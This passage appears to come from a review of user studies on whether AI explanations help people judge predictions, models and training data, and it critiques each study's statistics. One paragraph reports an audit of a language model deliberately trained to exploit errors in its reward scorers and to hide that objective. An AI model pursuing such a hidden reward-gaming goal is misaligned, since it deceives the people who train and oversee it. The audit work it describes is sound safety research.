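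Later work found similar results with other kinds of explanation. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* compared AI advice alone with advice accompanied by feature-based explanations, examples or both, in an experiment with 274 participants. None of the explanations improved any form of reliance. Those that included examples made people rely more on incorrect advice, although the examples seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret.

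That is hard to reconcile with the small study by Valerie Chen and colleagues, in which two similar past cases helped people notice when the AI might be wrong. Their participants were thinking aloud, which may have made them use the examples more carefully. Other results on examples are also mixed. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* cites an image-classification study in which examples helped people identify incorrect advice, and a bird-identification study in which examples that contradicted the AI's suggestion were especially misleading.

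Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people choose whether to over-rely on AI by weighing the effort of checking its answer against the benefit. A person who can check an answer in seconds will do so, but accepting the AI's answer is reasonable if working through the explanation takes longer than the decision seems worth. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* summarises their five studies as showing that explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easier to understand, and that people engaged with explanations more often when good performance earned them more.

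This is good evidence that explanations do not always lead people to accept predictions uncritically. It is weaker evidence that explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones, because the studies measured only over-reliance and did not record what people would have answered without the AI. Over-reliance also falls when people become warier of every prediction, as the SHAP results show.

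### Experts on their own tasks

Most of these participants were laypeople doing unfamiliar tasks. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with professionals. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects, and in the other, 113 radiologists in the United States each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the board or lung was to be sound. A randomly chosen half also saw a heat map of the image regions that influenced the score, so the experiments tested the effect of adding a heat map to the score.

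| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overridden | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| d′ | 2.61 | 4.06 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| c | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.45 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on sound cases and the accuracy on defective or diseased ones. It rose significantly in both experiments, and neither group took measurably longer to decide with heat maps.

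In the factory study, workers with heat maps accepted more of the correct predictions and overrode more of the wrong ones, though their overall readiness to accept predictions hardly changed. They found 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for workers without heat maps. Nearly three-quarters of those with heat maps did better than the AI alone.

However, the evidence about wrong predictions is thin. Judging by its reported accuracy, the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, and every worker saw the same five. Workers with heat maps overrode an average of 4.8 of these mistakes, compared with 4.3 for workers without them. The difference is statistically significant across workers, but a different five mistakes might have been easier or harder to spot.

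The radiologists' balanced accuracy, by contrast, rose because heat maps made them accept more predictions, both correct and wrong. Their d′ barely changed, while c shifted clearly towards acceptance. That shift helped because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 scans. On the other five, the radiologists with heat maps did slightly worse. Senoner and colleagues write in their discussion that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but their figures show this only for the factory workers.

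The radiologists would have been correct 90% of the time if they had accepted every prediction, compared with about 79% with heat maps and 71% without. But accepting every prediction would not have been good medicine, because the AI missed two of the seven scans with lesions. The radiologists found 90% of the lesions with or without a heat map, so the heat maps helped by reducing false alarms.

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professional scorers to mark arousals, the brief disturbances of sleep that doctors count when diagnosing sleep apnoea. An AI suggested where arousals began. In the "black box" condition it showed only these suggestions, while in the "white box" condition it also showed its confidence, its decision threshold and feature attributions for the signals behind each suggestion.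 When scorers used the AI to review their completed work, the white box improved performance by about 30%, though the evidence is less clear than that figure suggests.

That 30% is an improvement in the ratio of the scorers' F1 score to the AI's own, where F1 penalises both missed and falsely marked arousals. About half of the improvement comes from the scorers' own F1, which was 0.59 with the white box and 0.52 with the black box. The rest comes from the AI doing worse by itself on the white-box recording (0.66) than on the black-box one (0.75). Each condition used a different patient's recording, so even the scorers' higher F1 may reflect an easier recording. When scorers had the AI's help from the start, their F1 was slightly lower with the white box (0.54) than with the black box (0.58).

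The choice of which annotations to count as correct mattered even more. The AI's help raised the scorers' F1 from 0.42 to 0.56 when their work was judged against the clinical annotations Kraft and colleagues had used to train it. When their work was judged against a consensus of those annotations and the scorers' own unaided work, F1 was 0.57 with or without the AI. The scorers found more true arousals with its help but also marked more false ones. Kraft and colleagues conclude that, by this standard, the scorers could not reliably tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The scorers also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, so it is unclear how well anyone could have done.

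The scorers still trusted the white-box AI more than the black-box AI. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their trust at 8.8 for the white box and 7.3 for the black box, and their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4. One scorer, who said the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly, had the lowest precision in the study. After this scorer reviewed the AI's suggestions, their number of false arousals by the consensus standard rose from 156 to 236.

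### Explanations in conversation

A chatbot might help more than a fixed explanation, because users can ask it for what they need. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people and ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone whether an applicant was creditworthy, then saw the AI's prediction and decided again. A control group saw only the prediction. Another group also used a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores, a counterfactual and a tool for trying out changes to the application. The rest got the same explanations from one of three chatbots: one with fixed menus, one that also steered users back to the features behind their first decision, and one that ran on GPT-4.

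| Group | Accuracy | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 85% |
| Menu chatbot | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| Steering chatbot | 64% | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 87% | 93% |

The acceptance rates in the table are calculated from the reported accuracy and agreement, given that the AI was right on seven of the ten applications. Rounding could shift them by a point or two. People without explanations accepted correct predictions a little more often than wrong ones. Those given explanations accepted far more of both, and those given the GPT-4 chatbot accepted wrong predictions more often than correct ones. The four increases in agreement with the AI were statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy were not (p = 0.059). Every group scored below the 70% it would have reached by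 accepting every prediction.

The harm was clearest when participants started with the right answer and the AI then gave the wrong one. They kept the right answer 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the GPT-4 chatbot. These figures come from only three wrong predictions, the same three for everyone, so the exact percentages mean little. But all four explanation groups did significantly worse than the control group.

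Lack of effort is an unlikely cause, since participants with the GPT-4 chatbot spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for the control group. He et al. suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do. They did not measure this illusion, but it would fit their finding that users of the GPT-4 chatbot were worse than the other explanation groups at naming the features that mattered most to the model. They also added the GPT-4 group after preregistering the experiment, and newer language models might explain SHAP scores better.

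### Written reasoning from language models

When a language model answers a question directly, its explanation is usually an argument for the answer. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), such explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while showing sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites this result and investigates which type of explanation misleads people most.

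The researchers gave 125 people with a high-school education hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four correct and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly. They were randomly assigned to five conditions, with 25 people in each.

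| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

According to the abstract, reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and only the two-sided arguments helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The figures only partly support this. The full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by nearly 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones. Measured by d′, it improved people's ability to tell the two apart as much as the two-sided arguments did. Even the one-sided argument raised acceptance of correct answers much more than acceptance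 of wrong ones.

The figures also don't fit the paper's title very well. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation, and lowest, at 40.9%, when they saw two-sided arguments. The researchers attribute the high figure to people's limited knowledge of the subject, which is plausible, but by their measure no type of explanation increased false trust.

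All of these differences are uncertain because each rate comes from about 100 judgements. The estimated gain in discrimination from the full reasoning is about 15 points, plus or minus 19, even assuming the judgements were independent. That is consistent with either a useful benefit or none, as is the result for two-sided arguments. Showing both sides is promising but needs a much larger trial.

Participants' opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to whether it helped them judge the AI's answers correctly. They most often found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written that argument after the AI answered. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

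The way a model lays out its reasoning may also affect how easily people find a mistake in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people recruited in university classes solutions by GPT-5 in six formats. These included plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller subproblems. The researchers took correct solutions and planted a single error in some, such as a wrong sum or a false premise. Participants had to say which step was wrong, if any.

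With plain steps, participants located 95.5% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct solutions. With the plan format, they located 57.1% and raised false alarms on 19.2%. Yet the plan format was the most popular overall, with 26% of the votes against 22% for plain steps. Participants most often named the subproblem format as the best for locating errors. That preference had some basis, since the format came second in errors located (90.5%), but it also had the highest false alarm rate (20.8%).

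The false-alarm rates are consistent with about two mistakes in 26 answers for plain steps and five in 26 for the plan, a difference too small to support a conclusion. The difference in how well people located errors is more convincing. Comparisons with some of the other formats are less fair, because the researchers planted errors in only two formats for one of the three kinds of problem.

The experiment also tested whether people could spot planted errors, which is a narrower skill than judging whether an answer is right. A planted error sits in one identifiable step and contradicts something nearby. When a language model makes its own mistake, every step may look sensible and the mistake may lie in something it left out. Lim and colleagues chose planted errors because natural ones are hard to match across formats. That is reasonable for comparing formats, but it leaves open whether any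 of the formats would help people reject a wrong answer.

### Does an explanation add anything to a confidence score?

A confidence score takes almost no computation to produce and a second to read, so an explanation ought to beat it or add to it, but few studies have checked whether explanations do. In the survey by Labarta and colleagues, the score beat all five attribution methods by a wide margin, even though it was only the network's normalised output and not a true probability. Participants saw either a score or a heat map, so the survey could not test whether a heat map adds to a score.

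When Senoner and colleagues added a heat map to the score, it clearly helped the factory workers tell right predictions from wrong ones but did little for the radiologists. The factory experiment is therefore the best evidence in these studies that an explanation can give people useful information that a score does not. Earlier results were less encouraging, including the three in Fok and Weld's review where confidence alone did just as well.

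The sleep study's white box added confidence values and feature attributions together, so the study can't separate their effects. The scorers rated them almost equally helpful, at 8.5 and 8.4 out of 10. One scorer, back in the black-box condition, missed having the confidence display and the threshold. A third version with only confidence values would have shown whether the attributions were worth the extra time they took. The loan and exam experiments had no confidence condition either.

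Zhang and colleagues (2020), whose experiment Palod and colleagues summarise, found that showing people a model's confidence scores brought their trust closer to the model's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. People could not tell correct predictions from wrong ones when the confidence scores were similar.

Suppose a loan officer uses a calibrated model that is 95% confident on half of the applications and 60% confident on the rest. If she accepts every prediction, 77.5% of her decisions will be correct. If she is right 70% of the time on both kinds of application, she can reach 82.5% by accepting the confident predictions and deciding the others herself. But applications that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. If she is right on only 55% of the applications the model is less confident about, the same strategy gives 75%, which is worse than accepting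 every prediction. She can use the model's confidence to judge when to doubt it, but she still needs some other way to find the right answer.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that a reason for any result is easy to find. Only a few of these reasons come from experiments that varied only the supposed cause.

The best-tested factors are the effort of using an explanation and the reward for a correct answer, both studied by Vasconcelos and colleagues. There is also some evidence that the type of explanation matters. In Labarta and colleagues' survey, where the same people judged photographs with every method, it changed both how many predictions they accepted and how well they told correct ones from wrong ones. The other studies provide weaker evidence. The loan experiment shows only that having explanations raises acceptance, because all four explanation groups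 got the same kinds of explanation through different interfaces and agreed with the AI about equally often. The chatbot that steered users back to their own reasons was meant to make them think harder, but it did no better than the one with fixed menus.

How users' expertise affects whether explanations help them is mostly a guess. Senoner and colleagues studied only professionals, so their results cannot show that laypeople would have done worse, and their two groups of professionals responded differently to heat maps. Kraft and colleagues cite research in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts did not gain significantly. In the survey by Labarta and colleagues, experience with machine learning made no significant difference, but such experience does not imply knowledge of dog breeds.

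In the exam experiment, the effect of explanations may have depended on whether participants knew the answer. Among those who said they knew it, participants who saw no explanation judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly, compared with 64% for those who saw the full reasoning. Among those who said they could not solve the problem, the figures were 47% with no explanation and 59% with the full reasoning. Perhaps reasoning distracts people who already know the answer but helps those who have no other way to judge it. But participants placed themselves in these groups, and few said they knew the answer, so the pattern could easily be chance.

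None of these studies deliberately varied the model's accuracy. The AI was right on 97.5% of the circuit boards, 90% of the X-rays, 70% of the loans and 50% of the exam questions. Its accuracy determines whether accepting more of its predictions helps or hurts, which is why the radiologists gained from doing so. These experiments do not show whether people also look harder at explanations from a model they have seen fail.

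The most plausible reason for the factory result is that workers could check the spots the heat map marked. They had a picture of a faultless board beside the one they were inspecting, so they could compare the two and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist directed to a faint shadow on a lung still has to decide whether it is a lesion. This difference fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. But the two experiments also differed in the people, the AI's accuracy and the difficulty of the images. A direct test would keep the workers, boards and heat maps the same and take the reference picture away from half the workers.

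## Do explanations help users judge the model?

A bank deciding whether to deploy a loan model needs to know how the model will treat new applicants. Three of the ten rubric questions address this: whether the model uses features it should not, where it fails, and which of two models will do better on new data. Researchers can often check the answers reliably because they can build the flaw into the model themselves. The best-known success of explanation methods comes from such an experiment, but the results are much weaker when users don't know what flaw to look for.

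### A classifier that recognised snow

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a bad classifier on purpose. They picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten predictions from an algorithm that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. Eight predictions were correct, but the algorithm misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

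| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Trust in the bad model fell, as it should, and nearly all the students could now give the right reason. But every student saw the explanations second, so some of the change may come from seeing the pictures and hearing the question twice. The experiment also had no sound classifier for comparison, so it cannot rule out that LIME explanations make students suspicious of any model.

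Labarta and colleagues describe a test by Achtibat and colleagues that avoids the second problem. Participants judged two image classifiers, only one of which had learned to use the pictures' borders, so an explanation method that made people suspicious of both would have scored badly.

The flaw in the husky experiment was also easy to see. Snow fills much of a photograph, has an everyday name and is obviously not part of a wolf. Both mistakes suggested that snow was the problem, and 12 students had named it before they saw any explanation.

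### Heat maps that show the flaw, and users who hesitate

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, separately tested whether an explanation shows a flaw and whether people act on it, which the husky experiment had combined. For the first test, they pasted every bird in a set of training pictures onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting model could sort the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. Attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, placed weight on the background.

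For the second, 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The table gives the median ratings.

| Model | Gradient map | SmoothGrad map | Integrated gradients map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
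| Trained on mislabelled pictures | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the model trained on mislabelled images mainly because it predicted the wrong breeds. Wrong predictions were also the main reason they rejected a model whose top layer the researchers had reset to random values and a model tested on breeds it had never seen.

The heat map matters more when a model relies on the background, because such a model can still name the breed correctly. Most participants noticed that the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people "fail to identify defective models using attributions". This conclusion is harsher than the medians suggest, since the median rating fell from 4 to 2 with two of the three kinds of map. But everyone saw maps, so the study can't show how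 people would have rated the models without them.

### Confirming a suspected flaw and discovering an unknown one

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the missing control group in a larger experiment, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned only one of two groups that a model might rely on spurious cues, which are features that go with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it.

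Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. Some saw SmoothGrad heat maps, some saw the training examples that most influenced a prediction, and others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user has chosen. The control group saw only predictions.

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
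|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV results rejected the flawed model. When people had no warning, every kind of explanation lowered the flawed model's median rating to 3, the middle of the scale. People who saw influential examples also gave the sound model a median rating of 3, so by this measure they did not distinguish between the two models.

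The 2022 paper concludes that none of the methods works when the user does not know the cue. This is fair if "works" means that users reject the model. But among unwarned users, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating of the flawed model and not of the sound one, and these users' ratings of the flawed model differed significantly from the control group's. A median on a five-point scale is too coarse to rule out a small benefit, and in a real audit a middling rating might prompt someone to look further.

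A warning matters because all three methods depend on the user knowing what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues also trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital's tag to every training image of a child in the pre-puberty group. An engineer who suspects the tag can pick a tagged X-ray and ask for a heat map of the pre-puberty class. She can also collect pictures of tags and test them with TCAV, or look up which training images influenced a tagged case. Without that suspicion, she may never choose a tagged X-ray, and TCAV tests only the concepts she thinks of.

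Heat maps can also raise false alarms. The researchers scored each map's visual similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. Across four attribution methods, average scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 for bone-age models that relied on the tag, and still ranged from 0.46 to 0.61 for models that ignored it. When the cue was a blurred background, the maps for models that relied on it scored 0.21 or less. Many real cues are equally hard to see, and the paper cites a hip-fracture model that based its answers on the type of scanner.

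Someone who already suspects a cue can test for it more directly, without an explanation method. The researchers added the tag to X-rays that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to the pre-puberty class. They called a model flawed if more than 85% of predictions switched, and sound if fewer than 10% did for any cue and class. Explanations would therefore be most valuable for discovering flaws nobody suspects, but they helped users least with those flaws.

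*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic view, arguing that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues. Its evidence comes from comparing each method's output for flawed and sound models, not from users. An auditor with a single model has no sound version to compare it with.

Expert teams with better tools have found a hidden flaw in a language model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score its answers during training. Four teams who did not know this then looked for worrying behaviour. The three teams that could inspect the model's internals and training data found the objective. Their tools included sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily. The fourth team could only send the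 model questions, and did not find the objective. The result is encouraging, but with only four teams and several tools used at once, it is unclear how much the sparse autoencoders contributed.

### Explanations that leave out a forbidden feature

Users may also miss a flaw because the explanation hides it. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the other two. Its predictions were correct about 83% of the time.

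In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the classifier's own rules or one of three explanations of it. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender shown? | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | Yes | 9.1% |
| Explanation using all four features | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation using none of the four | No | 70% |
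| Explanation using jail terms and missed court dates | No | 88% |

The paper's headline result, that a misleading explanation made people 9.8 times as likely to trust the model, compares the last row with the first. The exact ratio is unreliable because each group had only about ten students. The 9.1% is probably one person out of eleven, and if one more had trusted the model, the ratio would have halved. The gap between roughly 10% and at least 70% is much less likely to be due to chance. The comparison group saw the real rules, so the result doesn't show how an explanation affects trust compared with no explanation.

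The misleading explanations closely matched the classifier's predictions. Each was a set of rules meant to imitate the whole classifier, and the most trusted one gave the same answer as the classifier for 98.2% of defendants in the test data. The rules could match the classifier without including race because other features carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani describe an extreme case where two features always have the same value. If the model uses one and the explanation uses the other, their answers always match, even though the explanation contains the wrong feature. A bank that checks only whether an explanation reproduces the model's predictions could therefore approve a model that uses race.

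The students judged sensibly. When they could see race and gender in the rules, nearly all of them refused to deploy the model, and their written reasons mostly concerned those two features. This is good evidence that people can tell whether a model uses forbidden features if the explanation lists its features truthfully. But the students had no way to notice when the list was untruthful. Six more students could explore the model from several angles, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. This remedy is promising but was tested on very few people.

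### Clinicians and a biased model

The law students judged a whole model at once, but doctors usually see a model's predictions one patient at a time. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), a randomised trial published in the medical journal *JAMA*, tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from a biased model in that setting. The 457 US clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from systematically biased models, one of which diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heat maps on the chest X-rays.

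| AI help | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore shows that these heat maps don't fully protect clinicians from a biased model, but they may recover more than half of the lost accuracy or none of it.

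### Where does the model fail?

A researcher would test whether users know where a model fails by asking them which kinds of case it gets wrong most often. A study of retail forecasts comes close to this test, but it starts from errors that users already know about. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (Lučić, 2022) presents MC-BRP, a method for explaining large errors in forecasts. For a forecast that turned out to be badly wrong, MC-BRP lists the ranges of input values that would have produced a reasonable forecast and shows how each input generally relates to sales.

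The user study had 75 participants. Those who saw the explanations answered factual questions about the model's predictions with 81% accuracy. They also agreed more strongly than the control group that they understood why the model makes large errors. Their trust in the model did not differ significantly from the control group's.

Learning why a model goes wrong is no reason to trust it more, so the unchanged trust does not count against the explanations. The study's bigger limitation is that participants knew which forecasts had failed. A retailer has to spot bad forecasts before the sales figures arrive. The researchers could have tested whether explanations help with this by showing people new stores and asking which forecasts would miss by a wide margin.

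### Which of two models will do better?

Explanations can more easily help users choose between two models, because users can compare them side by side. Ribeiro and colleagues used two classifiers that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. The first relied on details unrelated to religion, such as message headers and authors' names. The researchers made the second by removing many of these features by hand. They then tested both on web pages from other sources.

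| Classifier | Accuracy on posts from the same source | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Online workers who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts compared two models, one of which was trained on cleaned data. They saw both models' explanations for a handful of posts, with up to six words highlighted in each. In all four versions of the experiment, each with 100 participants, they were good at identifying the cleaned model as the better one, even though the other model had higher accuracy on the usual test. They did best with LIME explanations of posts chosen to cover the important features.

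This is a success on an important question, and the models' performance on new data determined the right answer. The study had no comparison group that chose without explanations, but the raw posts and predictions alone would probably not have been enough to choose correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people missed the serious problems in this same collection even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes.

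The comparison's design favoured explanations, though. The flaw consisted of readable words, and the researchers had removed much of it from one of the two models, so the explanations differed in how much of the flaw they showed. A bank comparing two models trained on the same loan records might find the same shortcut in both.

Online workers also used LIME to repair the original classifier. Ten people marked words they thought it should ignore, and the researchers retrained it once for each person. Five new people then worked on each of those ten classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which made 250 classifiers in the last round. Each chain of three people removed about 200 words in under 11 minutes when the algorithm chose the posts, and accuracy on the new web pages rose. The workers never saw those pages, so they can't have tuned their choices to them. But nobody tried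 giving workers a plain list of the classifier's most common words, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from LIME and how much from common sense about religion.

### Data scientists and the decision to deploy

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied professionals who use explanation tools at work rather than online workers. They watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had charts from a generalised additive model (GAM), which is easy to draw because it adds up a separate curve for each feature. The other five had SHAP charts for a more complex model.

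The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average, so predicted income jumped at that age. Four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. Another wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

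A survey of 197 other data scientists tested how closely people look at the charts. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This made them less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had not ignored the content, but they still rated the model about as ready for deployment as the other respondents did. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of respondents rated the model as more ready than not.

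Everyone in these two studies had an explanation tool. In a preregistered follow-up, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), Kaur, Conrad and colleagues added a group without one. They gave 119 practitioners a similar income model and five multiple-choice questions, such as which change to a person's details would reverse the prediction.

| Tool | Accuracy | Minutes spent on the questions |
|---|---|---|
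| None | 59% | 19.7 |
| GAM charts | 44% | 3.9 |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 4.6 |
| Microsoft's interactive dashboard | 41% | 3.3 |
| Google's interactive What-If Tool | 42% | 4.6 |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would have scored 40%. Practitioners with explanation tools did barely better. Their most common mistake was to choose an answer that looked obvious from the chart.

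The group without a tool still had some explanations. Its members had some code for measuring which features mattered, and they could open hints, at least one of which contained a chart that the other groups saw from the start. They opened three of the five hints on average, and more of them read the documentation and wrote their own code. The experiment is therefore better evidence against ready-made charts that people read quickly than against explanations in general. It also fits the over-confidence in the earlier study, because across all the groups, people who answered more accurately tended to be less confident and more inclined to think that the data contained errors, although both correlations were weak.

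## Do explanations help users judge the data?

Most of the 11 data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study did not question the jump at age 38, which came from falsified ages in the data. Their charts accurately showed what the model had learned, even though the data was faulty. A prediction can be well explained and still depend on wrong labels, on too few examples of people like the applicant, or on data from a population she doesn't belong to. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) warn that a model is unlikely to perform well where conditions differ from those in its training data.

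Koh and Liang created such a case with hospital records. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted. Only 24 patients were children under ten, and three of them had been readmitted. The researchers deleted 20 of the 21 who had not been, which left three readmissions among four children, and the model then misjudged many children in the test data. The model's weights did little to reveal the problem, since 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the feature marking a patient as a child. But when the researchers took one misjudged child and estimated how much each training patient had influenced the prediction, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

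### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates how the model's loss on one test case, meaning how wrong it is there, would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Koh and Liang's formula for the influence of a training example z on a test case z_test is:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

- L is the loss, and θ̂ stands for the trained model's parameters.
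- ∇L(z, θ̂) is the direction in which moving the parameters would increase the loss on the training example fastest. Extra weight on the example pushes the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around θ̂. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the push into an actual movement. Where the curve is steep, the other training examples hold the parameters in place and they barely move.
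- ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ converts that movement into a change in the loss on the test case.

A positive result means extra weight on the example would make the model do worse on the test case. Removing one of n examples is like reducing its weight by 1/n, so the estimated effect of removal is −I/n. The derivation assumes that training has found the parameters with the lowest loss and that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped. A neural network's loss is generally not bowl-shaped. Its Hessian is also very large (a million parameters would give a trillion entries), so Koh and Liang estimate the product they need without computing H in full.

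### One wrong label

Suppose a bank estimates an applicant's risk of default as the share of past borrowers in the same line of work who defaulted, and refuses anyone above 20%. It has lent to four seasonal workers, who all repaid, but a clerk recorded one of them as a default. The model puts the next seasonal worker's risk at 25%, so the bank refuses her, although she would have repaid.

A default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, and the loss is half the squared difference between the outcome and the predicted risk, so H is 1. The applicant's gradient is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25, and the mislabelled borrower's is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. The mislabelled borrower's influence is therefore −0.25 × −0.75 = +0.1875, while each of the others has an influence of −0.0625, so only the mislabelled record makes the prediction worse.

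The estimate for removing that record is −0.1875 ÷ 4, or about −0.047, which is larger in magnitude than the applicant's entire loss of 0.031. The formula holds for tiny changes in weight, and dropping one of four examples is a large change, but the ranking is still right.

The loan officer doesn't yet know that the applicant would repay, so she can't calculate the loss on the true outcome. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* instead measures influence on the model's own prediction. The mislabelled record stands out by that measure too, because it is the only one of the four that supports the refusal.

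Other methods would give her different information about the same case. In the table below, a prototype is an example chosen or generated to be typical of its class.

| Method | What the officer would see | Help with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Seasonal work raised the predicted risk | None |
| Influence scores | The fourth borrower, recorded as a default, at the top | Tells her which file to check |
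| Similar examples with outcomes | Three borrowers who repaid and one who defaulted | Some, if the list includes the fourth borrower |
| Prototype | A typical seasonal worker, who repaid | None |
| Dataset documentation | Only four seasonal workers, with outcomes entered by clerks | A general reason for caution |
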